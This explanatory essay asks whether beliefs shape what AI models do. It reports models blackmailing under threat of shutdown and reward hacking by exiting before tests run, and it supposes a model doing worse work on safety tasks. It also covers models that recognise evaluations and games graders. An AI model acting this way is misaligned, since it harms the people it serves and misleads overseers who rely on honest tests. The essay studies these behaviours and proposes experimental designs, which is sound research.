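There is no clear effect in either direction. But the model had voiced suspicion of a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the text, so there was little suspicion to remove. The training itself had a much larger effect. The original model blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs (50%), and the trained model in 33 of 240 (14%). Telling the model in its general instructions that its main goal was practical results rather than ethics also raised blackmail, from 11 to 23 of 60 runs. The model blackmailed in 14 of 60 runs when the tag stated the same goal as a fact.

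More capable models make such experiments harder. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in an evaluation much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests less useful. Models may also notice more than they mention. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned a grader. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because some models recognized such statements as a trap and chose the answer that would look best.

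### What models endorse and what they do

A model can defend a view in a way that looks sincere on any questionnaire and still not act on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a case in which a belief the model endorsed seemed to make its behavior worse. The paper studies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated ways. Stating in the training prompts that hacking is acceptable can prevent this, perhaps because hacking then no longer counts as misbehavior.

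Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by implanting the belief beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behavior. The model adopted the belief by every measure they used. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. They then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to hack the tests. Four runs of this model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of general misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs of a model that had learned to hack without reading the documents. The statement in the prompts still protected models that had not read the documents.

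Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between hacking and misconduct that the model had learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. They found that documents could create a new link. They trained a model on about 19,000 documents in which models that hack prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After the model then learned to hack, it justified its moral judgments by consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had much effect alone. The evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have overridden the original link.

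Training on documents can also teach a model values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that a model trained on documents meant to encourage compassion scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on instructions and answers. The effect also survived later training better. But the test measures only what the model says about animals. Testing whether it acts on the value would require tasks such as ordering food for a conference on a fixed budget, where nobody mentions animals.

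The same goes for decision theories. A model may recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem because many of its training texts do. An experimenter could test what it would choose by letting it allocate a real computing budget after a second copy has predicted its choice, in a task that doesn't resemble Newcomb's problem. If the model endorses taking one box but makes the equivalent of the two-box choice in this task, its stated theory is a poor guide to its behavior.

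*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looked inside two models for a link between their beliefs and their answers. The researchers gave the models questions with misleading claims, such as that an encyclopedia lists New York as the capital of France. While each model reasoned, they translated its internal activity into words at every layer and step, and counted how often each candidate answer appeared. If "Paris" appeared in 30% of those places and "New York" in 10%, Paris would lead by 20 points. The leading candidate tended to become the final answer. By slightly strengthening one candidate inside the model, the researchers could steer the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

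This is causal evidence, which a correlation between statements and actions can't provide. But the "belief" is a candidate answer that lasts for one conversation, and the "action" is giving that answer. The result doesn't show that a lasting belief about consciousness or ethics would affect how a model does a task in which neither subject comes up.

### Testing whether doubts cause worse work

A model's doubts about a task might also affect how well it does it. Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model completes 16% of them when the purpose is to make AI more capable, but only 10% when the purpose is safety research, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Its responses also express ethical doubts about the safety research. Another model does equally well on both versions, which suggests the safety versions aren't simply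 harder.

If the developer ran enough trials to rule out chance, this comparison would show that the framing affects the first model's work, but not why. The doubts may cause the drop in performance. The framing might also cause the doubts and the drop separately, if training has taught the model to express reservations about certain subjects and to do poorly on them. Or the model might write down doubts to justify giving up.

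To test whether the doubts cause the drop in performance, researchers would have to change the doubts while keeping the framing the same. They could use training documents to teach one copy of the model that research on evading monitors has led to better monitors, and another copy that companies have used this research to avoid oversight. If doubts cause the drop, the first copy should do better on the same safety tasks. If it stops voicing doubts but does just as badly, either the doubts were not the cause or it has only learned not to mention them.

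### Giving an AI a metaphysical belief

If beliefs can change behavior, developers might choose beliefs that make AI safer. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes a set of such beliefs called *Simulation Theology*. The AI would believe that the world is a simulation, that its creator runs it to train human beings for work elsewhere, and that the creator watches everything. It would also believe that harming people would undermine the simulation's purpose and make the creator more likely to end the simulation, which would end the AI too. Protecting humanity would therefore seem to the AI to be in its own interest.

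The idea comes from an analogy with psychopathy. People with strong antisocial traits may behave well only while someone is watching. Habdank cites research in which such people behaved better if they believed in a God who sees and punishes everything. Habdank presents the theology as a hypothesis to test rather than a claim about reality. The hypothesis predicts that an AI that has absorbed the theology will deceive people less than one trained only on human feedback, and will behave the same whether or not people are monitoring it.

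The human evidence is weak support for the prediction. Religious people with antisocial traits may differ from others in upbringing or community as well as in belief, and Habdank accepts that the pattern varies between groups and may not carry over to machines. There are also reasons to think the belief would be dangerous even if it worked at first:

- It relies on the AI wanting to survive. If the AI later rejected the theology, it might keep that desire and lose its reason to protect people. In the blackmail scenario, a model that faces shutdown already has a motive to harm someone.
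- It makes good behavior depend on what an overseer rewards, which is the weakness that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. Here the overseer is imaginary, so no one can correct the AI's idea of what it wants. Habdank's creator wants people to develop resilience under adversity, and an AI might conclude that it should supply the adversity.
- The AI might profess the belief without being guided by it, as Jose and Stastny's model did with reward hacking.

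Habdank could reply that any alignment method might fail when the AI reflects on it, and that a belief no observation can refute is at least hard to dislodge. But no observation could refute a different theology either, so none would stop the AI from adopting one.

A fair test would need at least three copies of the model. The first would train on documents saying that its creator watches it and values humanity, the second on documents saying that the creator watches just as closely but is indifferent to people, and the third on as many documents about something unrelated. If the first two both deceived people less than the third, the cause would be the belief in a watcher, or perhaps just the documents' emphasis on conduct. Only a difference between the first two would support Habdank's idea of tying the AI's survival to human welfare.

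### Designing a test and reading a null result

The continuum hypothesis would be a good first subject for an experiment on abstract beliefs, because logic makes a clear prediction. Neither the hypothesis nor its negation adds any conclusion about programs to ZFC, so any difference in how two copies judge programs would have to come from association or from the training. The experiment could go as follows:

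1. Write matching sets of documents in which mathematicians have come to accept the hypothesis or to reject it. Keep the length, tone and apparent authority the same, and leave out AI systems and any mention of whether set theory is consistent.
2. Train one copy on each set and a third on documents about another subject, and keep the original for comparison.
3. Check that the belief took. Each of the first two copies should state its view, use it in proofs about infinite sets and defend it when challenged.
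4. Compare the copies on questions about the hypothesis, on decisions about whether to run programs that someone has tried to verify, and on unrelated work.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with newly written documents, in case one set happens to contain a misleading phrase.

If the copies disagree about the hypothesis but make the same decisions about programs, the experimenters should rule out other explanations before concluding that the belief has no effect on those decisions. If the copies never recalled the belief during the task, the result shows only that this task doesn't bring it to mind. If they recognized a test, they may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted. Accepting the hypothesis could also have two effects that cancel out, such as making a copy trust proofs more but check them more carefully.

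The experiment may also be too small. Researchers would need about 490 independent trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 16% and 10% in the invented example about safety research. With 120, as in the main blackmail comparison, they would detect it less than a third of the time. Researchers who find no effect should therefore also report the largest effect their data can't rule out.

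A *positive control* checks whether a method can detect an effect at all. Experimenters run the same procedure on a belief that should affect behavior, or on a model they have trained to depend on the belief, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the method detects that effect but finds none for the continuum hypothesis, the null result is informative.

A test result applies only to the model tested, at that stage of its training. Højmark and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 opposite beliefs about a grader's coding style, and its behavior moved an average of only 2 percentage points toward the style it believed the grader had. In a version that had learned to reward-hack, the shift was 15 points. A belief that doesn't affect behavior now can start to after an update, so researchers have to rerun the test whenever the model changes.
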